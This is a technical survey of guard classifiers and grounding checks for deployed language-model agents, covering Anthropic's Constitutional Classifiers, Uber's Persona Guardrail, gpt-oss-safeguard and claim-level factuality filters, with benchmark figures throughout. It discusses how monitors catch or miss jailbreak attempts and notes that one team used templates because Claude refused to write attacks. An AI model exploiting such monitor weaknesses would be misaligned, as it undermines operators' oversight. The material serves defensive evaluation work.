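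Some developers make the guard reason about a text before it gives a verdict. Writing out the reasoning takes time, so newer designs avoid it. The model in *DT-Guard* (2026) learns from written reasoning but outputs only the user's intent, a category and a safety label. The model in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in internal numbers instead of words, and a separate component writes an explanation on request. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce the share of violations a model catches at critical threshold settings.

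### A policy supplied at run time

A guard trained on one policy is of limited use to an airline that wants to allow replies that quote published fare rules but block those that promise a refund. In a third design, the operator writes such a rule in ordinary language and includes it in the guard's input.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anybody can download. They are general language models with extra training in applying a written policy. OpenAI and ROOST, a group that works on online safety tools, also published a guide to writing the policies, *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The tests for *CourtGuard* put the policy in one part of the input and the question and reply in another. The model first wrote its reasoning and then, separately, its verdict.

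In one of OpenAI's own tests, the models had to apply several policies to the same text, and an answer counted only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger model managed this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). GPT-5, a far more general model, scored 43.2%. Requiring every verdict to be right makes these scores lower than the accuracy on a single policy would be. If there were five policies and a model were right on each 86% of the time, independently, it would be right on all five only 47% of the time.

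OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that works directly from the policy, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive. OpenAI uses a similar model internally. It runs small classifiers first to choose which content that model assesses, and sometimes shows the user the content before the assessment finishes. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard isn't entirely reliable, since it can refer to rules that aren't in the policy.

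The gaming platform Roblox trained a smaller model to adapt to new policies. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 384,233 examples from several datasets. They kept each dataset's own categories so that the model would learn to follow whatever list of categories it was given.

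They then tested the new model on 2,872 conversations labeled by Roblox's policy experts. Roblox's categories include asking for donations and directing users to other platforms, which few other companies prohibit. The new model's F1 score was 79.6%. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, scored 66.3%, and Llama Guard 3, which does well on standard tests, scored 3.5%.

This is weaker evidence for adaptable guards than it looks, because the model had mostly learned Roblox's policy in training. Nearly half of the training examples were synthetic, and a language model had written their questions from a document setting out that policy. When Nandwana and colleagues left these examples out, the score on Roblox's categories fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, so an operator with different rules shouldn't expect the higher score. A check also took about 870 milliseconds on average, which customers would notice.

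The model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of categories, including defamation and economic crimes, and the operator can add a written policy that changes how the model applies them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed its classifiers to keep models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, for example, it restricts advice on purifying certain chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The team considers the list of permitted content essential for limiting false blocks.

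A language model used the constitution to write questions, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team translated and paraphrased these for variety, then trained one classifier for questions and another for replies. The classifiers don't receive the constitution at run time. The reply classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

In automated tests, Claude with the classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 3,800 more per million requests. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

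*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that fixes a weakness of the reply classifier, which never saw the question and so could miss a harmful reply that looked innocent on its own. The new "exchange classifier" judges the reply together with the conversation before it. In tests by people trying to defeat the system, the rate of serious failures fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, but the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

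To reduce computation, the team put a check that needs little computation in front of the one that needs more. The first check only decides which conversations need a closer look and doesn't block anything, so many false alarms are acceptable. In the final version, this check is a linear probe. As a language model writes, it calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a logit.

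The guarded model has to calculate those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

When the probe's score is high enough, the conversation goes to a second classifier, which the team made from a small Claude model. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is a score of about 0.44. Combining the two models helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

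Anthropic ran this version in shadow mode on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier alone.

The abstract presents the system as improving both cost and refusals, but the evidence on refusals is weaker. The first paper's figure was 0.38%, but the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production traffic when the team rebuilt it for comparison. The exchange classifier refused 0.038%, less than the final system. The percentages also count all refusals, so they don't show how many were false blocks.

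An airline that rents its model through an API usually can't use a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. Users who are determined enough can evade any of these classifiers.

### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Most companies have more reason to worry about an agent that strays from its job than about weapons. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber built for this problem. It checks the user's message before the agent runs and the agent's reply afterwards, comparing both with lists of allowed and forbidden "intents".

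An intent is a short description, not a keyword. An airline might allow "explains the fare rules for the customer's booking" and forbid "reveals another passenger's details". A language model receives the lists and the reply and outputs "allow" or "block", so a reply can match an intent even if they share no words.

For a new agent, another language model drafts the list of allowed uses from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The filter then runs in shadow mode, and the team adds legitimate uses that the draft missed.

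The team also tried comparing messages with stored examples, and training a classifier on each agent's lists. The first method required constant upkeep of the examples, and the trained classifier did worse on new agents or after the lists changed. Uber therefore chose a language model that reads the lists at run time. The company wanted nine in ten calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, which models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't do consistently over the network. So it compared open models that it could run itself, using questions to one typical agent:

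| Model | Acceptable questions approved | Off-topic questions approved | Attacks approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

The smallest model was the fastest, but it would have blocked between a third and half of the acceptable questions. Uber chose a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it has much of the ability of a large model but needs closer to the computation of a small one. It approved more attacks than any other model in the table, which Uber accepted in return for speed and very few false blocks. The comparison covered only users' questions, though Uber uses the same model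 to check replies.

#### The PAGE benchmark

To measure how much the lists help, Pal and colleagues built PAGE, a collection of 2,180 labelled messages. Of these, 2,076 belong to four imaginary agents that handle office documents, Slack messages, banking and travel, and the other 104 are harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Some messages came from earlier human-written tests and some from Claude Opus 4.8. Others came from templates, partly because Claude refused to write attacks.

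The hardest out-of-scope messages are sensible requests to the wrong agent, such as asking the banking agent to book a flight. There are 288 of these. The team also included 180 mixed messages, which add a forbidden request to an acceptable one, but left them out of the main results. That leaves 1,004 acceptable messages, 500 attacks and 496 out-of-scope messages:

| What the guard received | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope caught | False blocks |
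|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed intents | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed intents, refined | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Forbidden intents only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowed plus forbidden intents | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A general description was enough for the guard to catch most attacks, but it helped much less with harmless messages outside the agent's job. The allowed list helped the guard catch those. A list of forbidden intents can't replace it, because nobody can list everything outside an agent's job.

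The team refined the allowed list by looking at the guard's mistakes and rewording the intents. Refining and testing the list on the same messages would exaggerate the gain, so the team also split PAGE in half, refined the list on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy still rose, from 92.4% for the original list on the first half to 96.0% for the refined list on the second.

Adding forbidden intents to the refined list cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but more than doubled the false blocks. Pal and colleagues conclude that the extra list isn't worth having. Whether it is depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a bank might well prefer to use both lists. Uber's production system still includes a shared list of forbidden attacks.

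These results combine users' messages with agents' replies, which is their main problem for an output filter. Fewer than 800 of the 2,000 scored messages are replies. The appendix breaks down the results for the refined list by agent, with false blocks ranging from 0.8% for travel to 6.4% for banking, but it doesn't separate users' messages from replies. The guard could score noticeably below 95.9% on replies alone. It also judges each message without the earlier conversation, so it would have trouble with the reply about uploading a certificate. The team plans to add that context later.

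#### Speed and errors in production

Uber measured the live service's speed separately from the comparison of models. The guard outputs only one token, and about 93% of its input is the same instructions and lists every time, so the service can process that part once and reuse the result. On a single chip handling 5 to 50 calls per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten finished within 57 to 61. The slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and at least 104 at the heaviest. These times exclude delays in the network and the rest of the application. To keep them low, the service rejects inputs of more than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of traffic, without running the guard.

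Pal and colleagues report false-block rates below 1% and false-pass rates below 2% in production across various agents. To find errors, a stronger model labels a sample of messages without seeing the guard's decisions. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree, along with some where they agree. Both error rates are lower than on PAGE, probably because ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases. The paper doesn't report how many messages the rates are based on, or give separate rates for replies.

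### Specialist subjects

Guard models can miss harm that only an expert would recognise. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset to allow for risk. A reply on how to hide large haircuts could help someone commit fraud, but a general guard model may classify it as harmless advice about hair.

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had language models write harmful and harmless questions about them, along with replies. Three other language models labelled the results. The test set has 2,275 items, all in English.

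On replies, the team's model had an F1 score of 92.7%. WildGuard, an open guard model from 2024, scored 77.4% overall and only 62.8% on medicine. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.6%, so it missed nearly all the replies it should have flagged. The team emphasises its 15.3-point lead over WildGuard, but Aegis-Guard, another open model, scored 87.2% on replies.

Specialist training probably doesn't explain the lead either. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist examples from the training data, the F1 score on questions fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, but the score on replies fell only to 92.0%. Perhaps the replies were easier to judge because a language model had spelled out the harmful advice.

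The labels are also limited because experts checked only the finance items. Those experts were co-authors of the paper who work in banking, and they agreed closely with the language models. For medicine and law, the test measures agreement with language models, which may have missed what a doctor or lawyer would notice.

### Scores, languages and labels

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a policy violation only if the model is well calibrated, so that about nine in ten replies with that score are violations. Zaratiana and colleagues found in early experiments that GLiGuard was overconfident, and changed its training to discourage extreme scores.

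Even a well-calibrated model will overestimate the chance of a violation when violations are much rarer than in its training data. Suppose half of the training examples were violations, but only one live reply in 100 is. On the training data, a score of 0.9 means the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. Among live replies, safe ones outnumber violations 99 to 1, so if nothing else has changed, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%. The Qwen Team saw a related effect when it doubled the share of safe examples in training. The model then passed borderline texts that it had previously labelled unsafe.

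An operator can set the threshold by its results rather than treat the score as a probability. Anthropic set the thresholds for its earlier design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same thresholds produced refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.038%, so even a threshold based on real conversations may need adjusting.

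A classifier can also support a language while having little training data in it. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data. Eleven other languages, including Korean and Thai, account for most of the rest, and all remaining languages share less than 6%. Much of the data outside Chinese and English is machine-translated, so it may miss local slang and insults.

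OpenAI published results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they come from a test of general knowledge, and the company says they don't directly measure classification. The larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting, so it probably can't apply a policy equally well in both.

People also disagree about which texts are unsafe. Qwen3Guard's two modes show how much this affects test scores, because the model's labels stay the same and only the treatment of the "controversial" label changes. On questions from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. On Aegis, another dataset, it scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. The people who labelled Aegis evidently counted much milder texts as unsafe. The difference was smaller for replies, at most 2.4 points for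 the smallest version.

Test sets often leave out the texts that labelers disagree on most. Roblox's experts added a label only if two out of three agreed on it. Choi and colleagues dropped an item unless at least two of their three models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialist examples. An operator can't drop such replies from live traffic, so a guard will probably have a higher error rate there than in tests.

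## Checking an answer against the retrieved evidence

A grounding check splits a reply into claims, finds the evidence for each one in the retrieved documents, scores how well the evidence supports it, combines the scores, and compares the result with a threshold.

### From reply to verdict

Suppose the airline's agent drafts this answer: "We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You'll need to send us the death certificate. You can do that even if you've already flown."

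A language model usually splits the reply into claims, because each claim has to make sense on its own. The checker can't verify "You can do that" until the model rewrites it as "Customers can apply for the reduced fare after flying." Mistakes at this step affect the verdict. If the model drops the words "in the immediate family", the checker will judge a broader promise than the one the customer reads.

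Next, the program looks for evidence. It can pick the passages closest in meaning to each claim, or give the checker all the retrieved text. The checker then scores each claim, here from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). The scores in this example are invented:

| Claim | What the retrieved page contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. | The same offer | 0.98 |
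| Customers have to send the death certificate. | A request for a copy of the certificate | 0.95 |
| Customers can apply for the reduced fare after flying. | A rule against claims after travel | 0.20 |

The average of the three scores is 0.71 and the minimum is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.7, a filter that uses the average would pass the reply, while one that uses the minimum would block it. Blocking is right because the customer could lose money on the third claim even if the page fully supports the other two. Averaging also hides a false claim more as replies get longer. For example, nine claims at 0.98 and one at 0.20 average 0.90.

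Using the minimum score makes false blocks more likely as the number of claims in a reply grows. Suppose each supported claim has a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, and these errors are independent. A fully supported reply with three claims then has about a 6% chance of being wrongly blocked, and one with ten claims has about an 18% chance. An operator who switches from the average to the minimum should retest the threshold, and will probably have to lower it.

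Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared the two rules on *RAGTruth* (2024), a dataset of nearly 18,000 replies that language models wrote from supplied documents. The replies answer questions, summarise texts or turn structured records into prose, and people marked the words that the documents didn't support. Bouke's score for a sentence comes from a language model that calculates how probable the sentence is with the evidence in its input, and again without it:

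*gap* = average over the sentence's tokens of [log *p*(token, with evidence) − log *p*(token, without evidence)]

A sentence that draws on the evidence becomes much less probable when the evidence is removed, so a small gap between its probability with and without the evidence suggests that it is unsupported. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen reply with unsupported content scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scoring each reply by its lowest gap gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average gap. On meeting summaries, the figures were 0.697 and 0.608. The advantage was not statistically significant on a third dataset, of short factual answers, or on RAGTruth when smaller models did the scoring.

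### Requiring a citation

An operator can use a weaker rule that requires every answer to include a citation. A program can enforce this without a model by checking that the answer links to one of the retrieved documents. The rule blocks answers with no source and gives customers a source to consult. But a citation only shows that the search returned the document, which may still contradict the answer, as the linked page did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

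Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial question-answering products on 1,000 factual questions, three times each. On questions whose answers were in the knowledge base, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers, and 98% of them cited sources, so a rule requiring citations would have stopped only one. Google's product attached retrieved passages to all 70 of its wrong answers, but also to practically all its right ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* concludes that the search usually found something that didn't settle the question, and the model answered anyway.

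A filter can close this gap by checking each sentence against the passage it cites. This is stricter than an ordinary grounding check, because a sentence fails if the model cites the wrong page for a fact that another page supports. Picking the right passage is hard. Bouke's program returns the passage whose removal makes a sentence least probable. Three people graded the passages it chose for 120 sentences that the evidence supported. The chosen passage fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and partly in another 24.5%.

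### Ways to score support

The simplest score is the share of a claim's words that also appear in the evidence. It takes almost no computation, but it fails on the claim that matters here. "Customers can make bereavement claims after travel" shares six of its seven words with "Customers cannot make bereavement claims after travel." A made-up name or date can also look supported because of superficial keyword matches in the retrieved text, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

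Their method extracts the names, numbers and noun phrases from a reply and compares each with the evidence. For numbers, it divides the count that appear in both texts by the count that appear in either, so a reply with "90 days" scores 0 out of 2 against a page that gives 30 days. It also removes the best-matching passage and scores the claim again, on the assumption that real support survives small changes to the evidence. That assumption suits facts that appear on many pages better than a refund rule that the airline may state only once.

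#### Entailment models and MiniCheck

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It can learn that "cannot" reverses a rule, which word overlap ignores. These models are small. DeBERTa, for example, has 184 million parameters. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues used it to check short biographies against Wikipedia pages, and it did at least as well as language models prompted to score each claim. The abstract reports a more than 100-fold saving in computation, but the paper's estimates for 2,000 tokens give a saving of about 29-fold over gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold over Qwen3-8B, the two language models in that comparison. Bouke tested an entailment model on single sentences from RAGTruth, where its AUROC of 0.721 was the lowest of the five existing checkers compared.

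*MiniCheck* (2024) presents small models trained to check claims against documents. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, which include realistic errors and claims that draw on several sentences. The best model has 770 million parameters and outputs a support score. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost, though GPT-4 is now a very old baseline.

Results for MiniCheck on RAGTruth vary widely. Bouke tested it on one sentence at a time and found an AUROC of 0.831 when it was given all the evidence and 0.792 when it was given one passage at a time, presumably because some sentences rely on two passages. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested it on whole replies and found an AUROC of only 0.663, about the same as ranking the replies by length alone (0.664). The most likely explanation is that MiniCheck was trained to check single claims, so it loses much of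 its accuracy when replies aren't split first. However, the two tests also used different samples, and ranking sentences is a different task from ranking replies.

A later version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from the MiniCheck paper that combines eleven human-labelled datasets, including part of RAGTruth. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 84.0% on the RAGTruth part and 77.4% overall. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a checker gets right.

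#### Marking the unsupported words

LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski published in 2025, skips the splitting step. Its encoder reads the documents, the question and the reply in one pass and estimates whether each token belongs to an unsupported passage. The program highlights these passages in the reply, so a filter could in principle remove them. The reply's overall score is the highest score of any passage. This works like the minimum rule in the airline example, except that a high score here means less support.

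The larger of LettuceDetect's two original versions has 396 million parameters and takes 81 milliseconds per reply on a data-centre graphics processor. Rathmayr and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.864 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth. It scored highest on prose written from structured records (0.897), where an error is often a wrong value, and lowest on summaries (0.746), where a fluent paraphrase can include something the source never contained.

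#### A language model as judge

An operator can also give a general language model the evidence and the reply and ask whether anything in the reply is unsupported. The model can answer yes or no, give a score, or write out its reasons. This takes no training, but the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues tried one simple prompt on four open models. The AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.728 across three sizes of Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.1 scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing. They describe these figures as a lower bound because they didn't adapt the prompt to each model.

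Judges do much better under other conditions. In Bouke's test, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.853 when asked about one sentence at a time. It was the most accurate checker tested, but used about 28 times as much computation as MiniCheck. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini about whole replies and measured an AUROC of 0.820 to 0.888, depending on the task.

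Training helps a small judge even more. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored between 0.642 and 0.790 on the three RAGTruth tasks. After Parchiev and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth's labelled replies, it scored between 0.918 and 0.935, higher than anything else they tried. An airline would need thousands of its own labelled replies to repeat this, because RAGTruth contains no conversations about fare rules.

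Employees who review blocked replies will want to know why each one was blocked. HalluGuard, also built on Qwen3-4B, writes a justification that refers to the relevant parts of the document. It scored 84.0% balanced accuracy on the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.1%. Qwen3-4B without the extra training scored 83.7% with the same prompt, so the training hardly improved the verdicts on this kind of text. Over all eleven datasets, the training raised the score from 73.8% to 75.7%.

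#### Grounding Probes

Unlike Anthropic's linear probe, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe doesn't need access to the internals of the model that writes the reply, so it can check replies from any model, including one that the airline can reach only through an API. A second model, the observer, reads the documents, the question and the finished reply but writes nothing. A program takes the observer's internal numbers from a layer near the middle of the network and averages them over the reply's tokens. The linear probe turns these averages into the probability that the reply contains something unsupported.

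The team trained the probes on 15,090 RAGTruth replies and tested them on 2,700 others:

| Method | Output | AUROC | F1 | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | Support score | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms |
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5, 3 billion) | Probability of "yes" | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect (396 million) | Unsupported passages | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
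| Grounding Probe (3 billion) | One probability | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe (14 billion) | One probability | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| 14-billion probe plus LettuceDetect | One probability | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

The times for MiniCheck and the judge come from other machines, so they aren't comparable with the rest. LettuceDetect and the probes also had an advantage because they were trained on RAGTruth's own training replies. Kovács and Recski worked on both, so the study compares two of their own methods with other people's.

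The probes rank replies better than LettuceDetect, but LettuceDetect has the better F1 score at the usual threshold of 0.5. The last row uses a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.45 for LettuceDetect and 0.55 for the probe. One reason to run both is that they have different weaknesses. On summaries, for example, the larger probe scored 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746. Another reason is that a probe alone can't show which claim is wrong.

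An airline should expect worse results than these. Six 2023 models produced the replies in RAGTruth, and more than a third of the test replies contain something unsupported. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the best of the six, made unsupported statements in about one reply in ten. The large probe's F1 score at the 0.5 threshold fell to about 0.40 on those two models' replies, and the combination's fell to between 0.56 and 0.58. Newer models probably make even fewer and subtler errors. The probes also do worse on conversations than on questions with one answer. On HaluEval, a dataset not used in training, their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering and 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue.

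### Amazon's grounding check

AWS scores grounding and relevance separately, as in the London and Tokyo example. In another AWS example, a bank's documents give 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge for a credit card, and the reply gives 23.99%. The reply is relevant, and a check that only looked for the number in the source would pass it, but it is ungrounded because the figure belongs to a different fee.

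The application has to mark which text counts as evidence, and the check combines all the marked text. If the airline marks the bereavement page but not the booking its tool looked up, a correct statement of the customer's flight date will look ungrounded. The evidence can be up to 100,000 characters long, the question up to 1,000, and the reply up to 5,000 (roughly 800 words). A grieving customer who explains her situation at length could exceed the question limit, so the application may need to shorten her message first.

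To score relevance, AWS checks a long reply in chunks and counts the whole reply as relevant if any chunk is. A reply that answers the question in one paragraph and goes off topic in the next can therefore pass.

AWS offers the check in two tiers. The Classic tier, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything that isn't in the evidence, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. "I'm sorry for your loss" could count against the airline's reply, and so could "You'll need to apply today", even if the page requires an application before travel and the customer flies tomorrow. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation. It also scores different wordings of the same reply more consistently, and covers more languages than Classic's English, French and Spanish. For conversational uses on this tier, AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7 for both scores.

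The airline would probably find the Classic tier unusable for a chat agent, but the Standard tier can let more bad inferences through. A model might infer from "reduced fares after a death in the family" that a customer who has already flown deserves a partial refund. The airline also has to take care when updating the check through the API, because leaving out the tier resets the check to Classic.

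### Setting the threshold from labelled answers

An operator who picks 0.7 has no particular reason to expect any given error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, calculate the threshold from labelled answers so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. Instead of blocking a reply, their method deletes its weakest claims:

1. Collect *n* past questions and their answers. Split the answers into claims, score every claim, and have people label it correct or incorrect.
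2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would have removed all the incorrect claims. It lies just above the highest score of any incorrect claim.
3. Sort these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take number *k*, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and *α* is the error rate that the operator will accept.
4. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and join the rest into a reply.

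The guarantee is then

1 − *α* ≤ *P*(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

Every answer, including the new one, has its own lowest safe threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the new answer's threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions among the old thresholds. The chance that it is no higher than the *k*-th smallest old threshold is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*.

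With 30 labelled answers and an accepted error rate of 10%, (30 + 1) × 0.9 is 27.9, so *k* is 28 and the chance is 28/31, or 90.3%. For an error rate of 5%, *k* is 30, so the operator has to use the highest of the 30 thresholds. One incorrect claim with an unusually high score then determines how much the filter deletes from every future reply.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieved documents, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of those answers contained the claim. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled answers. With only 25 labelled answers per set, accuracy varied between sets with a standard deviation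 of about 9 percentage points.

#### Empty replies

A reply with no claims left contains no incorrect claims, so it counts as correct under the guarantee. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to answers based on up to three rounds of searching, with 60 questions from each of three datasets. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers counted as correct, above the 95% target. But about 90% of the answers were empty, and only 72% of the others were free of unsupported claims.

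The pair then tested agents that decide for themselves whether to search again. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, report these results for GPT-6 Luna with a target of 95%:

| Dataset | Fully supported, no filter | Fully supported after filtering, empty replies excluded | Questions that still got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 81% | 95% | 36% |
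| Natural Questions (search queries) | 65% | 89% | 17% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 85% | 96% | 51% |

Few airlines would accept a filter that left half their customers without an answer, let alone five in six. A target of 80% left far fewer questions unanswered on Natural Questions, where 79% still got an answer and 78% of those answers were fully supported.

Two choices in these experiments probably made the losses larger than necessary. Each threshold came from only 30 labelled answers, so the 95% target always set it to the highest value those answers gave. Rehman and Yeh also scored claims by similarity, multiplying how close a document is to the search query by how close the claim is to the document. This measures whether the texts are about the same thing, so a claim that contradicts a page can score as high as one that the page supports. When incorrect claims score that high, the threshold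 has to rise, which removes many correct claims too. An entailment score should do better, but it won't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues found that every scoring method they tried, including entailment, kept few of the correct claims at high targets.

#### Questions unlike the old ones

The guarantee also depends on new questions and answers resembling the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption in two ways. First, they set the threshold with labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Accuracy could fall below the target, particularly on mathematics problems. Second, they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set raised accuracy again, but left many more replies empty.

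An airline that changes its model or rewrites its fare rules should therefore label a new sample and recalculate the threshold. Even when nothing changes, the guarantee covers all questions together, not each type separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about baggage and 100 are about refunds. If 99% of the baggage replies and 60% of the refund replies are free of errors, then 891 + 60 = 951 replies are free of errors, which satisfies a 95% guarantee. To protect customers who ask about refunds, the airline would have to label refund questions separately and give them their own threshold.

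### Supported and true

A claim can match the retrieved documents without being true. There are four possible cases:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The current policy page contains the rule. | An outdated page still offers refunds after travel. |
| Unsupported | The model remembers the right rule, but the search missed the page. | The model made the rule up. |

An ideal grounding check passes the top row and blocks the bottom one. It gets the top right cell wrong because the fault is in the document store, which the airline has to fix by removing old versions or recording the dates on which each rule applies. If the search returns both the old page and the new one, a checker can still detect the conflict. One of the entailment scores that Chen and colleagues tested treats a claim as contradicted if any sentence in the evidence contradicts it, even if another sentence supports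 it. A checker that uses only the best match would pass the claim because the old page supports it.

In the bottom left cell the check blocks a correct answer. To find out how often products answer without support, Do Rosario and colleagues used questions whose answers were absent from the knowledge base. They had collected one web document for each of their 1,000 questions, and 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions in the test and called them canaries. A product that really relies on its documents should decline to answer them. With three attempts at each question, every product faced 54 trials:

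| Product | Canary questions answered | Of those, correct | Accuracy when answering, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 53 | 33 | 97.0% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 12 | 6 | 98.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9 | 6 | 97.5% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. Google's product nearly always answered, and 33 of its 53 unsupported answers were right because the model knew the facts from its training. A perfect grounding check would have blocked all 53, and losing the correct ones would matter for a trivia service. An airline should mind much less, since it doesn't want customers to rely on a model's memory of last year's fare rules. In their paper, do Rosario and colleagues expect unsupported answers to be wrong more often on private documents, though they didn't test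 this.

The study's scoring also discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0. A product that is right with probability *p* earns an average of *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. Any answer to a canary question counts as wrong. Google's product had the most correct answers overall but came second to OpenAI's under this scoring.

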